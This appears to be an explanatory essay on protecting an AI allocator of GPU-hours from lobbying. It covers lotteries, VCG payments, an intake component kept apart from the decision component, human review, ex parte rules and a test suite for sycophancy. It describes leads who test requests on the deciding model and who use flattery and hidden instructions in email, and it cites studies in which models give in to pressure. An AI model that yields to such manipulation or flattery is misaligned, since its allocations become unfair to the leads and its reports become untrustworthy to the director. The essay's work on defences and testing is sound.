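Clerks in the Chinese experiment couldn't practice their lobbying on a copy of their supervisor, but leads at the institute can practice on the model that decides. Everyone there knows which model it is, so a lead can use her own account to try 20 versions of her request on it and send the one that gets the most hours.

The director could keep AIs from two developers and have software choose between them at random after the messages arrive. In the slanting model, a slant that works on only one of the two AIs brings half the return. A lead would then put in half as much effort, and the loss from her lobbying would fall to a quarter. But many tricks may work on both. Żatuchin found that AI models share a preference for AI-written text, and choosing at random would not reduce the return for a lead who exploits that preference.

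Choosing at random each week whether the model or the director reads the requests might work better. Praise might sway the model but annoy the director, and an old friendship might sway only the director. A lead who doesn't know which of them will read her request has more reason to write about its merits, just as the Chinese staff turned to work that both supervisors valued. The drawbacks are that the director would have to read the requests in some weeks, and that similar requests might get different answers.

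Hiding the AI's instructions would be a poor substitute. The leads would gradually work out what the AI rewards, and in the meantime none of them could check whether it had followed its rules.

### Lotteries among near-equal claims

Lotteries also reduce the benefit of lobbying, because they leave the final choice among similar claims to chance. Suppose the AI has one block of 100 hours that it can't usefully split, and it scores the four projects at 71, 70, 69 and 55 out of 100. If its scores are uncertain by about five points, it can't tell which of the top three is best, so it could draw lots among them. The institute would give up at most one point of expected quality, since the three average 70. The three project leads would no longer need to polish their appeals to gain a point or two.

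The draw removes the incentive to lobby only for leads who are already in it. A lead just below the cutoff still has a strong reason to lobby, because one more point would raise her chance from zero to one in four. The director could give lower scores smaller chances instead of none, but then every extra point would again improve a lead's chance. The director should also set the margin for "nearly equal" before the AI reads the appeals, because otherwise the leads will lobby about that too.

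A random draw is impartial each time, but it may not divide the hours evenly over time. With a one-in-four chance every week, a lead can expect to win about 12 or 13 draws in 50 weeks, but she might easily win only nine. Taking turns would spread the hours more evenly and let the leads plan ahead, but it wouldn't account for changes in the projects. Software outside the model should make the draw and record it, so that nobody can persuade the AI to draw again.

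### Making honesty the best policy

Economists have looked for rules under which people gain nothing by misreporting what they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes the main obstacle, a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. If a rule uses neither chance nor payments, and always gives each person a best strategy that does not depend on what the others do, then it must either let one person decide or allow only two possible outcomes. Gibbard later showed that, under some technical conditions, allowing chance adds only random mixtures of such rules.

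The director could, for example, pick a lead at random each week and let her set the shift. That lead would have no reason to misstate her wishes. But the shift would swing between extremes, and a lead who cared slightly would have as much influence as one who cared deeply.

Payments offer a way round the theorem. The best-known scheme is called VCG, after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Each person states how much each outcome is worth to her, the allocator picks the outcome with the highest total, and each person pays for the harm that her participation does to the others. Suppose the AI must choose between a large shift and none. The leads have credits that they can also spend on equipment or travel, and they state these values:

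| Lead | Outcome she wants | Value to her in credits | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Large shift | 30 | 20 |
| Carla | Large shift | 20 | 10 |
| Beth | No shift | 25 | 0 |
| Dev | No shift | 15 | 0 |

A simple vote would tie, two against two. With VCG, the large shift wins by 50 credits to 40. Without Ana, no shift would have won by 40 to 20. Her participation makes the other three worse off by 20 credits, so she pays 20. Without Carla, no shift would have won by 40 to 30, so she pays 10. Beth and Dev don't change the outcome, so they pay nothing.

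Suppose Beth exaggerates and states a value of 40. The "no shift" option then wins by 55 to 50. Without Beth, the large shift would have won by 50 to 15, so she must pay 35 credits for an outcome worth only 25 to her. This leaves her 10 credits worse off than if she had been honest. Ana would gain nothing by stating 60, because her payment depends on the other leads' values and would still be 20 credits. If she understated her value as 15, she would lose the large shift, which is worth 10 credits more to her than she would pay for it.

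The scheme has serious weaknesses at the institute. If Beth and Dev agree to bid 100 each, "no shift" wins by 200 to 50. It would still win by 100 to 50 if either bid were removed, so neither of them pays anything. Leads who want the same thing can overturn the decision for free this way, and their assistants could easily coordinate the false bids. The payments also deter leads only if credits are worth something outside the scheme, which favours leads with larger budgets. Ana and Carla's 30 credits must go to the director or another use, because returning them based on the leads' bids could restore the incentive to lie.

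VCG reveals how much each lead values a shift, but the AI also needs to know how much the shift is worth to the institute and to people outside it. A lead might pay a great deal for hours that would earn them a promotion but produce a useless result. The scheme suits decisions that matter mainly to the leads, such as who gets the convenient daytime hours.

### Learning from what people do

An AI can also learn what people want by watching them work, which means people lose more by sending false signals. Fickinger and colleagues study this with an *assistance game*, in which a robot infers what people want from their actions. Their robot serves several people and is designed to maximize their combined benefit. A person who is the only one served has no reason to mislead the robot, because they share the same aim, but when there are several people, each may gain by exaggerating the differences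 between them.

The evidence for this is a simulation of two people moving around a grid of 30 squares, with no human subjects. The squares had three kinds of feature, and the second person liked two of them almost equally. When the first person liked only one of those two, the second person did best by demonstrating her preferences honestly. When the first person liked only the third feature, the second person did best with a misleading demonstration, which pulled the robot's later behaviour towards what she wanted. This resembles a lead exaggerating because she expects someone else to push for something different.

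A lead does better by being honest when misleading the AI would lose her more in her own projects than she could gain from its decision. Suppose each lead first runs her own projects for several rounds. The AI then makes one decision for everybody, counting each lead's most frequent choice as her vote. Ana's favourite option is worth 10 a round to her and her second choice is worth 8. To change her vote, she would have to run her second choice in at least half of the rounds and lose 2 each time. With more than ten rounds, she would lose more than 10, which is more than she could gain from the AI's decision. Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

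With fewer rounds, some people can still gain by lying, though fewer than in an ordinary vote. For three voters and three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that one ninth of all possible sets of preferences are open to manipulation when people announce their votes but not when they demonstrate them. In a later paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) similarly conclude that people reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions.

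The director could use this idea by giving each lead some hours to use as she likes. If Ana tells the AI that her long-term run is urgent but uses her own hours for something else, the AI learns something it would not have learned from her emails. The drawback is that the leads must control enough hours for a false signal to hurt them, and those hours go where each lead wants rather than where they would do the most good overall. The AI also learns little about how strongly a lead feels from seeing only her first choice. Fickinger and colleagues show that a robot that knows only everyone's favourite can keep choosing badly for the group, for instance when three people slightly prefer one option and a fourth is desperate for another.

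### Separating intake from the decision

The remedies so far change what the leads gain by lobbying, but the director can also build the system so that less of the lobbying reaches the component that decides. One component reads the messages and fills in a form for each project, with the hours requested, the deadline, the state of the run and a link to the evidence. A second component receives the four forms in random order, labelled A to D, and makes the allocation. It never receives the praise, the anger or the names. This is masking in the other direction, since it hides from the allocator who is asking.

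A lead could still lobby the intake component. If she persuaded it to record 300 hours for a run that needs 120, ordinary software could check the number against the logs. The intake component should have no power to allocate anything, and the decision component should accept only the fixed fields, so that an instruction hidden in an email can't reach it.

The form should hold numbers and short quotations, not a prose summary. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, customers were 32 per cent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries had a more positive slant. An intake component that summarized appeals could similarly make weak projects look stronger, and the decision component would be unable to detect this.

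The software should also remove names before the intake component estimates anything, such as the chance that a run will finish. In a study discussed online in *Value leakage*, Claude Opus 4.8 gave different estimates of the chance that the AI bubble would pop depending on whether the question mentioned Anthropic or OpenAI. A reader who reanalysed the data found that the gap varied about fivefold across three wordings of the question. Whether the gap was statistically significant depended on how the test treated the wording. If small changes in wording matter this much, the intake component should ask about every project in exactly the same words.

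Removing names won't make the projects anonymous, because there are only four and a request for 64 processors to model proteins identifies its lead. A form also leaves out facts its designer did not foresee, such as a lead's warning that a shared storage system is about to fail, which concerns everyone. The form therefore needs a field for unusual facts. A person should read that field because it will be the obvious place to put an emotional appeal.

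### What a human signature adds

Many organizations would have a person approve the AI's decisions as a final safeguard. A person at least has different blind spots from the AI, whereas *Project Vend* showed that a second AI can share them. But a person who sees the AI's answer first may not form an independent opinion. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, experts followed an AI agent's lean 86 per cent of the time, although the lean was random and unrelated to the right answer. Suppose the institute's AI favours the wrong team in ten weeks of the year and the director goes along with it at the same rate. She would stop one or two of the ten mistakes, and her approval would make the others look as though somebody had checked them.

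Telling people that an adviser is biased may not protect them. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants believed it came from a bank with a disclosed interest. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund had less effect. A lead who has won over the AI may therefore mislead the director more easily through its recommendation than in person.

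Doing more checks does not necessarily make a review better. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than others. A director might likewise open the usage logs, confirm that the run crashed, and approve a shift of 180 hours without asking whether the crash justified only 120.

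The director could easily write down a rough allocation from the same forms before she sees the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before making up their own minds. If she had 100 hours in mind and the AI proposes 180, she has a reason to look into the difference.

She could not do this properly for every decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at set points, according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and relaxing the requirement once a system has proved reliable. At the institute, stopping a three-month experiment that nobody can restart should need the director's approval, but granting an extra 20 hours this week should not, because the hours can be made up next week. The leads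 would know this, and one could avoid the director's attention by asking for 20 extra hours in each of ten weeks, so the software should also count the running total.

Reviewers also need the freedom to disagree with the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and suffer no career penalty for slowing things down. An administrator judged by how many allocations she approves per hour is unlikely to question many of them.

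Because the director can override the AI, the leads can lobby her too. If she often adds hours after a private conversation, the leads will treat the AI's decision as negotiable. She can make lobbying her less rewarding by reviewing the forms without names, requiring a written reason for every change and letting the other leads see which of them loses the hours.

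## How the AI should treat the people who lobby it

Fixed weights and human reviews limit what a lead can gain by lobbying, but the AI still has to read and answer her messages. Judges and regulators also get many of their facts from people who want a particular result, and their rules on private conversations with one side are a useful model for an allocator.

### Private contacts with one side

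Lawyers call a private communication with one side *ex parte*. The main American rule for government agencies is section 557(d), reproduced in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*. When the law requires a formal hearing, the rule bars interested outsiders and the officials deciding the case from privately contacting each other about its merits. An official who receives such a message must put it and any reply on the public record. If the contact was a conversation, the official must put a memorandum of its substance on the record. The agency can require a party that knowingly broke the rule to explain why it should not lose its claim.

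Judges follow similar rules. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015), a judge who accidentally receives a private message about the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties. A judge may discuss scheduling with one side if nobody gains an advantage and the others can respond. A judge may also confer with each side separately to settle a civil case, but only if the parties consent.

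The National Center for State Courts' *Ex parte communications* describes a New York case that shows why disclosure matters. Two sources privately told a judge that a defendant had violated a protection order. The judge did not disclose the tips but repeated the accusation as fact at a pre-trial conference and again when accepting a plea. The state's conduct commission publicly admonished the judge in 2017.

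An AI that keeps notes could later mistake one person's complaint for a fact. Suppose Dev tells it that Ana's team leaves machines idle at night. If the AI writes only "Ana's team wastes hours", it may rely on that the following week, and Ana will have had no chance to reply. The note should name Dev as the source and record whether the logs support the claim.

Disclosure also helps when there are too many messages. *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017) describes how partisan emails about an executive order flooded the judges of a US appeals court. The court's technicians worked on a filter, but many emails arrived before it was ready, so the clerk notified all the parties about them. A lead whose assistant can write 200 messages overnight could flood the institute's AI in the same way.

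The strictest versions of these rules would suit the institute badly. Under a US education regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Filing of ex parte communications* (1980), officials publish a forbidden message but don't count it as evidence. If the AI disregarded a report of a crashed run in this way, the unused hours would go to waste. For rulemaking without a formal hearing, ACUS, a body that advises US agencies on procedure, opposed a general ban on private communications, partly because a ban might keep out relevant information. But it wanted agencies to put written messages on the merits promptly into a file that anyone could inspect.

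The institute could do much the same by posting every message about the hours, not just the leads' main requests, where all four can read and answer it.

The Massachusetts rule forbids judges to investigate the facts themselves, but the AI should check the usage logs. It should then show the leads what it found, because logs can also be misleading. For example, a machine that looks idle may be waiting for data.

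### Equal hearings and no private promises

The AI should invite all four leads to write by the same deadline and ask them the same questions. It should ask which runs they have planned, what would happen if each run had to wait, which dates are fixed, and where it can check those dates. Each follow-up question gives a lead another chance to argue, so the AI should send follow-ups to anyone whose answer is incomplete, not only to the leads who reply quickest.

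The AI should not promise anyone hours until it has heard from everyone. The National Center for State Courts (2009) quotes a model code of conduct that bars candidates for judge from making statements that "commit or appear to commit" them on cases likely to come before the court. The AI should also avoid appearing to commit, since a hopeful lead at the institute may take "that sounds reasonable" as a yes. It can still make promises about the procedure, such as that it will check the logs and announce the allocation on Friday.

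The AI should record which facts changed its decision and by how much. If it shifts 180 hours and attributes 120 of them to a crashed run, anyone reading the record can see that 60 hours have no stated reason. An AI can also invent figures that add up, so the record doesn't prove that the AI decided on those grounds, but it does give the leads and the director specific claims to check.

The AI should give the losing lead reasons specific enough to dispute. In formal proceedings, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give reasons on every material issue and to rule on each objection. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could make such explanations easier to understand, for example by telling a disability claimant exactly what the medical evidence failed to establish. The institute's AI might tell Beth that she has 40 fewer hours this week because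 Carla's run must finish by Friday, while Beth's can pause and resume from a saved state. If her run can't resume, Beth can point out the mistake.

When the AI finds a mistake, it should look for the same mistake in all four projects. Suppose it misjudges each lead's needs by 20 hours every week, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. Ana reports every guess that is too low and none that are too high. If the AI corrects only what she reports, she gets 20 hours too many in half the weeks and the right number in the rest. She gains an average of 10 hours a week, or 500 hours over 50 weeks, which the other leads lose. The AI never favoured Ana and was right to grant each of her corrections, but it should also have looked for the errors that nobody had a reason to report.

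Some disagreements are about priorities rather than facts. Suppose 40 spare hours would let Beth finish two runs or Dev finish one, but Dev has had the fewest hours this month. Beth should get the hours if the institute wants the most results, and Dev should get them if it wants to even out the shares. The AI should ask the director which she wants and apply her answer to later cases of the same kind.

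If the institute leaves such a choice to the model, the answer could depend on which model it bought, because models disagree about what is fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports how often language models judged proportional allocations to be fair, meaning those in which everybody gets at least an equal share by their own valuation. Phi-4 judged all of them fair, Gemini 2.5 Flash 82 per cent and Gemma 3 only 35 per cent. When given a selfish persona, Phi-4 judged just 3 per cent of them fair.

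### A reply to a flattering message

On Tuesday morning, Ana writes to the AI: "You're the fairest scheduler we've ever had, and I know you understand how much this project means to all of us. Our main run crashed last night and lost six hours of work."

The AI checks the log and replies: "Thank you for reporting the crash. The log shows that the run last saved its work at 20:10 and stopped at 2:10. It was using ten GPUs, so repeating the lost work would take about 60 GPU-hours. I have added that figure to your project's entry, where the other leads can comment until noon on Thursday. I will decide all four allocations after that. If the figure is wrong, could you send me the correct one and tell me where I can check it?"

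The crash now counts as 60 hours of extra need, the amount the log supports. Ana may not get those hours, since another project may need them more. The AI thanks her for the report and doesn't mention the compliment. It doesn't scold her for it, because the crash is real whether or not she was trying to charm the AI. The software shows her whole message to the other leads, which will probably discourage flattery more than a rebuke would.

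A model trained to please might have written, "That's so kind of you! Don't worry, we'll make sure your team gets what it needs." Ana could reasonably take this as a promise of hours that the AI may later have to give to somebody else.

### Being heard and accepting a loss

Careful procedures take time, and researchers have studied whether they make people readier to accept a decision that goes against them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, looked at decisions by AI. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems whose features varied at random. This is how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points:

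| Feature | Increase |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
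| Independent audit for bias | 6.8 |

People valued the right to a second review about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30 per cent. A director therefore shouldn't assume that leads will stop wanting an appeal once her AI is accurate. But the choices were hypothetical, the appeals took no time or effort, and the experiment didn't test how people react after a real AI has turned them down.

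*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react to losing, although the AI in it only interviewed people and made no decisions. The 181 participants voted on proposals about work, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and then saw a simulated result that always went against them. Some had given a 45-minute interview to an AI beforehand. Some explored other participants' views and heard recordings of their experiences before seeing the result.

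The interview made people feel more heard, by about half a standard deviation, but had no clear effect on their trust in the result. Seeing the other participants' reasons raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations among people who had not been interviewed, but by only about 0.18 among those who had. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview made people feel more invested, so they reacted worse to losing. At the institute, long, friendly conversations with each lead might therefore build less trust than letting the leads read one another's cases.

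People may resent being consulted if they think it changed nothing. In *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen*, Corgnet and Hernan Gonzalez (2014) had pairs of people play a game in which one could ask which option the other preferred. Asking benefited those who then followed the answer. Those who ignored it angered their partners, who transferred less money to them, yet most of those who asked were reluctant to change their minds. The AI can't give all four leads the hours they want, so it would do better to ask about their runs and deadlines, which it can use even when it turns down a request.

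Other research suggests that people value being heard even when they don't get their way. Esaiasson, a political scientist, and his co-authors found that politicians won more acceptance by listening and explaining than by following majority opinion, provided that people believed the politicians had paid attention. People who didn't get their way were hard to convince that the politicians had. In *Action or opportunity*, an experiment with 100 students, ratings of fairness depended on whether people had the chance to speak, not on whether they used it. The AI should therefore invite a quiet lead to write even if she usually declines.

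A fair procedure can also make losing more painful, because the loser can't blame the process. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* describes this as one explanation for studies in which fairer treatment had little effect or backfired. The AI could make losing easier by explaining how the hours will be used elsewhere and by not ranking the leads' projects by merit. Some political scientists doubt that procedure matters much compared with whether people get the result they want.

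Acceptance is a poor test of whether a decision was fair. Fulay and colleagues fixed the results in advance and chose the profiles to match, yet seeing those profiles still raised trust. An institute could likewise make its leads more content with a warm interview and a well-chosen display while ignoring everything they said. The director should therefore judge the hearings by whether good evidence changes the allocation, not by how content the leads are.

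### Helping a lead who argues badly

Suppose Beth writes only, "Cutting our hours this week would be bad," while Ana sends two well-argued pages. The AI could ask Beth what work would stop and whether it could resume later. She might then explain that her run has no saved state, so pausing it would mean repeating 300 hours of work. If the AI didn't ask, it might cut her hours and waste that work, which would hurt the institute as well as Beth.

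Ana could fairly object that the AI is building her rival's case when she spent time preparing her own, and that every hour it gives Beth may come from Ana's project. The AI may also be too ready to believe an argument it helped write. The shared taste for AI prose that Żatuchin found could give Beth's request a further advantage once the AI had rewritten it.

Courts face a similar difficulty. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists professional lawyers for the parties and a judge who directs the case fairly among the safeguards of a fair trial. It also asks how to keep people who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't. The institute's leads have no lawyers, so the AI has more reason than a judge to draw out the facts.

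The AI can help the leads make their cases without taking sides if it asks for facts and leaves the arguing to them. For example, it can ask Beth, "Can the run resume from a saved state?" This helps her report something she knows, and the AI can ask Ana the same question. Telling Beth "You should stress that Ana's deadline is flexible" would be advice on how to win. If the director wants the leads to have such advice, she should give them all the same separate assistant, which should have no access to the allocator's notes.

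The AI could also send each lead a short summary of her case before deciding and ask her to correct any errors. The American Arbitration Association includes this step in its AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties check the AI's understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then reviews the outcome and can revise it (AAA-ICDR, 2025). However, Quinn Emanuel's *What Is the AI Arbitrator?* (2026) reports that the system had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. There is therefore no evidence yet from its cases on whether the check helps people who argue badly.

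The argument for helping is weaker when presenting a case well is part of what the allocator wants to reward. A funder may want to know whether a project leader can defend her plans, as the "la Caixa" committee does in its interviews. This doesn't apply to GPU-hours, because an eloquent lead doesn't make a run any better.

### Whether persistence shows need

The AI should treat repeated requests as some evidence of urgency, because a lead with an urgent problem has more reason to keep writing than one without. Suppose half of all requests are urgent, and leads send 60 per cent of the urgent ones at least three times but only 20 per cent of the others. The probability that a request sent at least three times is urgent is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent.

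Repeated messages become less informative once leads learn that repetition works. If they start sending three messages for 55 per cent of their ordinary requests, the probability that a request sent three times is not an ordinary one falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.55), or about 52 per cent, which is hardly better than chance.

The same reasoning harms quiet people from the start. With the original figures, a request that arrives only once or twice has a one in three chance of being urgent. If Beth never writes more than once, even when she is desperate, the AI would infer that she probably isn't desperate. France's 2019 national debate, a public consultation prompted by the Yellow Vest protests, suggests how misleading this inference can be. The Paris School of Economics' *Public consultations* reports that the areas where people trusted one another most contributed most to the debate. Their demands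 differed substantially from those of the protesters.

The AI should give extra hours for new facts, not for extra messages. But it shouldn't discard repeated messages, since a lead may be writing again because the AI misunderstood her the first time. When she writes a second time, the AI should check once whether its summary of her case is right.

If the director wants to let the leads signal urgency, she could give each of them one "urgent" flag a month. A lead who uses hers on a routine request has none left if a run crashes later that month, so the AI would learn more from a flag than from a fifth email. The signal would still be imperfect, since a lead with no emergency by the end of the month might use her flag anyway.

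### Sharing arguments and keeping confidences

Posting every message lets the other leads correct mistakes. If Ana writes that her deadline is fixed, Dev might point out that the funder has granted extensions before. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that seeing the other side's reasons may also help the losers trust the outcome.

Openness has drawbacks, including some for the allocator. A lead may hide a failing experiment if her rivals will read about it, so the AI would keep giving hours to work that should stop. Leads may copy whatever argument won last week. Some facts should also stay private. If Carla tells the AI that a colleague is seriously ill and asks to move 40 of this week's hours to next week, posting her message would be cruel to the colleague.

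Keeping the reason secret isn't fair to the others either. They would see 40 hours move without knowing why. Carla could get the same result by inventing an illness, and people who might know it was false would have no chance to object.

Before anyone writes to the AI, the director should tell the leads that it will share whatever affects the hours but not personal details. Carla could then report her colleague's illness to the director or a personnel officer, who would confirm it. The shared record would show only that someone not competing for the hours had verified an absence and that 40 hours had moved to next week. With only four teams, the other leads might still guess whose colleague was away. The AI should warn Carla of this and let her withdraw the request before it posts anything.

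Work problems deserve less protection. If Carla's experiment is failing, that affects how many hours it should get, so the others need to know about the failure to check the AI's decision. The AI could post that the run is behind schedule without including her account of what went wrong. If a lead offers information only on condition that nobody else learns of it, the AI should explain, before she shares it, that it can't use such information in the allocation.

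## How to test an allocator's resistance

The director has set the rules, but she doesn't yet know whether the AI follows them. She can't find out from its explanations, because it can cite a crashed run as its reason even when it reallocated hours because of praise. She has to change one thing at a time and see how the allocation changes.

### Staying put and moving

A good allocator changes its allocation when a relevant fact changes, but not when only the style of a message, the identity of its writer or the amount of pressure changes. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, define a similar pair of conditions for language models. A model shows *pressure independence* if it gives the same answer to the same evidence regardless of pressure, and *evidence responsiveness* if it gives different answers when the evidence points in opposite directions. They call a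 model sycophantic if it fails either condition.

For the institute, let *h* be the hours a lead receives. The conditions are then

|*h*(with pressure) − *h*(without pressure)| ≤ ε, with the facts fixed, and

|*h*(fact A) − *h*(fact B)| ≥ δ, with the pressure fixed.

The director chooses the two limits. If a crash justifies 60 more hours, she might allow pressure to move the allocation by up to 10 hours (ε) and require the crash to move it by at least 40 (δ).

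A lottery passes the first condition perfectly, so a director who tested only for resistance to flattery could choose one over any available AI. Praise can't improve a lead's chances in a draw, but a lead who needs more hours because a run crashed has no better chance either. Under a rule that gives every lead 250 hours, neither praise nor a crashed run changes the allocation.

Developers can make a similar mistake when they train a model to stand firm. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two behaviours separately in four small open models. They first asked each model a question. If it answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. If it answered wrongly, it received a reference note with evidence for the right answer, presented either neutrally or as the user's own opinion. These are the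 average results before any retraining, in per cent:

| Model | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a neutral note | Corrects it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

The researchers then trained the models to hold firm. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama 3.1 gave in fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its mistakes also fell, by about 50 points. Training the models both to hold firm and to correct their mistakes helped, but in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set, the two behaviours still didn't both improve. Many of the same parts of the network drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change only one.

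*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore calls for judging any remedy by how much useful updating it preserves as well as how much sycophancy it removes. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) adds that a model should disregard a source it has been told is unreliable. If the director has warned the AI that one machine's log is faulty, the AI should move few or no hours in response to an entry in that log.

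### A test suite for the four leads

The director can start with a realistic week: four messages, four sets of usage logs and 1,000 hours. She then makes one change at a time:

| Test | What she changes | What should happen to the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Swaps two leads' names and leaves the projects alone | No change for either project |
| Rank | Calls the same lead "professor" or "junior researcher" | No change, unless her policy gives rank some weight |
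| Dialect | Has the same facts written in another dialect | No change |
| Flattery | Adds three sentences of praise | No change |
| Writing quality | Gives one of two equal projects a polished request and the other a plain one | Equal shares |
| Repetition | Sends the same message five times | Little or no change |
| Order | Moves a message from first to last | No change |
| Long conversation | Lets all four leads argue for 40 messages without new facts | No change from the first allocation |
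| Real change of fact | Alters the logs so that one run needs 60 more hours | A rise for that project |

A *swap test* changes one feature of a request while holding the facts fixed. The name, rank and writing tests check for the favouritism and persuasion asymmetries that researchers have found in other models. Some of the tests need controls. Three sentences of praise also make a message longer, so the director should compare them with three neutral sentences of the same length. Otherwise she could mistake an effect of length for an effect of flattery. In the writing test, she should also repeat the comparison with the polished request written for the other project, in case the two projects are less equal than she thought.

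*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar design for models that decide legal questions. It varies the quality of the advocate and the order of the arguments, and examines how much of the persuasion comes from legal content and how much from rhetorical form.

Four messages can appear in 24 orders, but the director needs only four of those orders to put each message in each position once. She should also vary the order in which messages arrive, because a model that passes a test with a shuffled list can still favour whichever message comes first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had AI agents choose among three identical businesses. The strongest models picked about equally from every position in a list of search results. When the businesses sent offers one after another, however, the agents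 took the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever took the third.

The long conversation tests whether an allocator that resists lobbying at first gives in later, as models in Muses-Bench did with confidential information. The leads should take turns speaking and contradict one another, because an AI that agrees with each of them may drift towards whoever spoke last.

The most revealing tests are those in which the pressure contradicts the evidence. Mohsin and colleagues paired each question with two opposite sets of evidence and always applied the pressure in the same direction. At the institute, Ana could insist that she needs 100 more hours while her logs show that her run finished early. A stubborn AI would ignore both Ana and the logs, and a pliable one would give her the hours. Only an allocator that resists pressure and responds to evidence would cut her share.

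### From movements to a score

Each result is a change in a lead's share of the 1,000 hours, so 10 hours is one percentage point. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the director should run each version several times and compare the averages. She should also rerun the unchanged version to see how much the shares vary by chance.

Let *S* be the average size of the movement across the tests of style, identity and pressure, and *F* the average movement across the changes of fact. Their ratio,

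*S*/*F*,

expresses how much lobbying moves the allocator relative to evidence. The director should average the repeated runs of each test before she ignores the plus and minus signs, or random variation will look like a response to style.

Suppose she tries four allocators, and that the change of fact justifies a rise of 6 points:

| Allocator | Movement from style (*S*) | Movement from facts (*F*) | *S*/*F* |
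|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.3 | 5.5 | 0.05 |
| Eager to please | 4.0 | 8.0 | 0.50 |
| Stubborn | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The ratio separates the careful allocator from the other three but doesn't distinguish the eager one from the stubborn one, so the director should keep all three numbers. She should also compare *F* with the justified movement, because the eager allocator overreacts to facts too. She needs the result of each test, because an average can hide a serious failure. An AI that ignores praise but takes 5 points from everyone who writes in a dialect isn't fit for use, even if its average is good.

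### How many trials it takes

Small biases are hard to detect. Suppose the AI has one block of hours to award between two equally good projects, so that each should win half the time. The director wants to know whether praise raises a lead's chance from 50 to 55 per cent. She accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that is (statisticians call this 80 per cent power). With separate sets of cases for the plain and flattering versions, the number of trials in each set is

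*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. She needs about 3,120 trials in all. To detect a rise from 50 to 51 per cent, she would need about 39,000 trials in each set.

Pairing can save most of this work. The director gives the AI each case twice, once with the praise and once without, and looks only at the cases where the winner changes. Suppose praise turns a loss into a win in 7.5 per cent of cases and a win into a loss in 2.5 per cent. The difference is still 5 points, but about 310 pairs, or 620 trials, are enough to detect it, because pairing removes the differences between cases. If the AI's choice were close to a coin toss every time, the winner would change in about half the pairs, and she would again need nearly 1,570 pairs.

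Recording hours instead of wins can also help. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 20 hours, about 126 pairs would reveal an average shift of 5 hours.

The pairs should come from many different weeks and projects. Running one case 310 times shows only how the AI treats that case, and an author's name can affect one text but not another. The director should also expect false alarms. If she runs eight separate tests on an unbiased AI, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will seem to show bias. She should repeat any alarming test on fresh cases before acting on the result.

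### Claimants who are paid to win

To find out what people will do once they discover what works, researchers would need human claimants who gain something when they win. A fixed set of messages can't show this. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), nobody had published a comparison of people and language models in the kind of contest that Tullock's formula describes as of May 2026.

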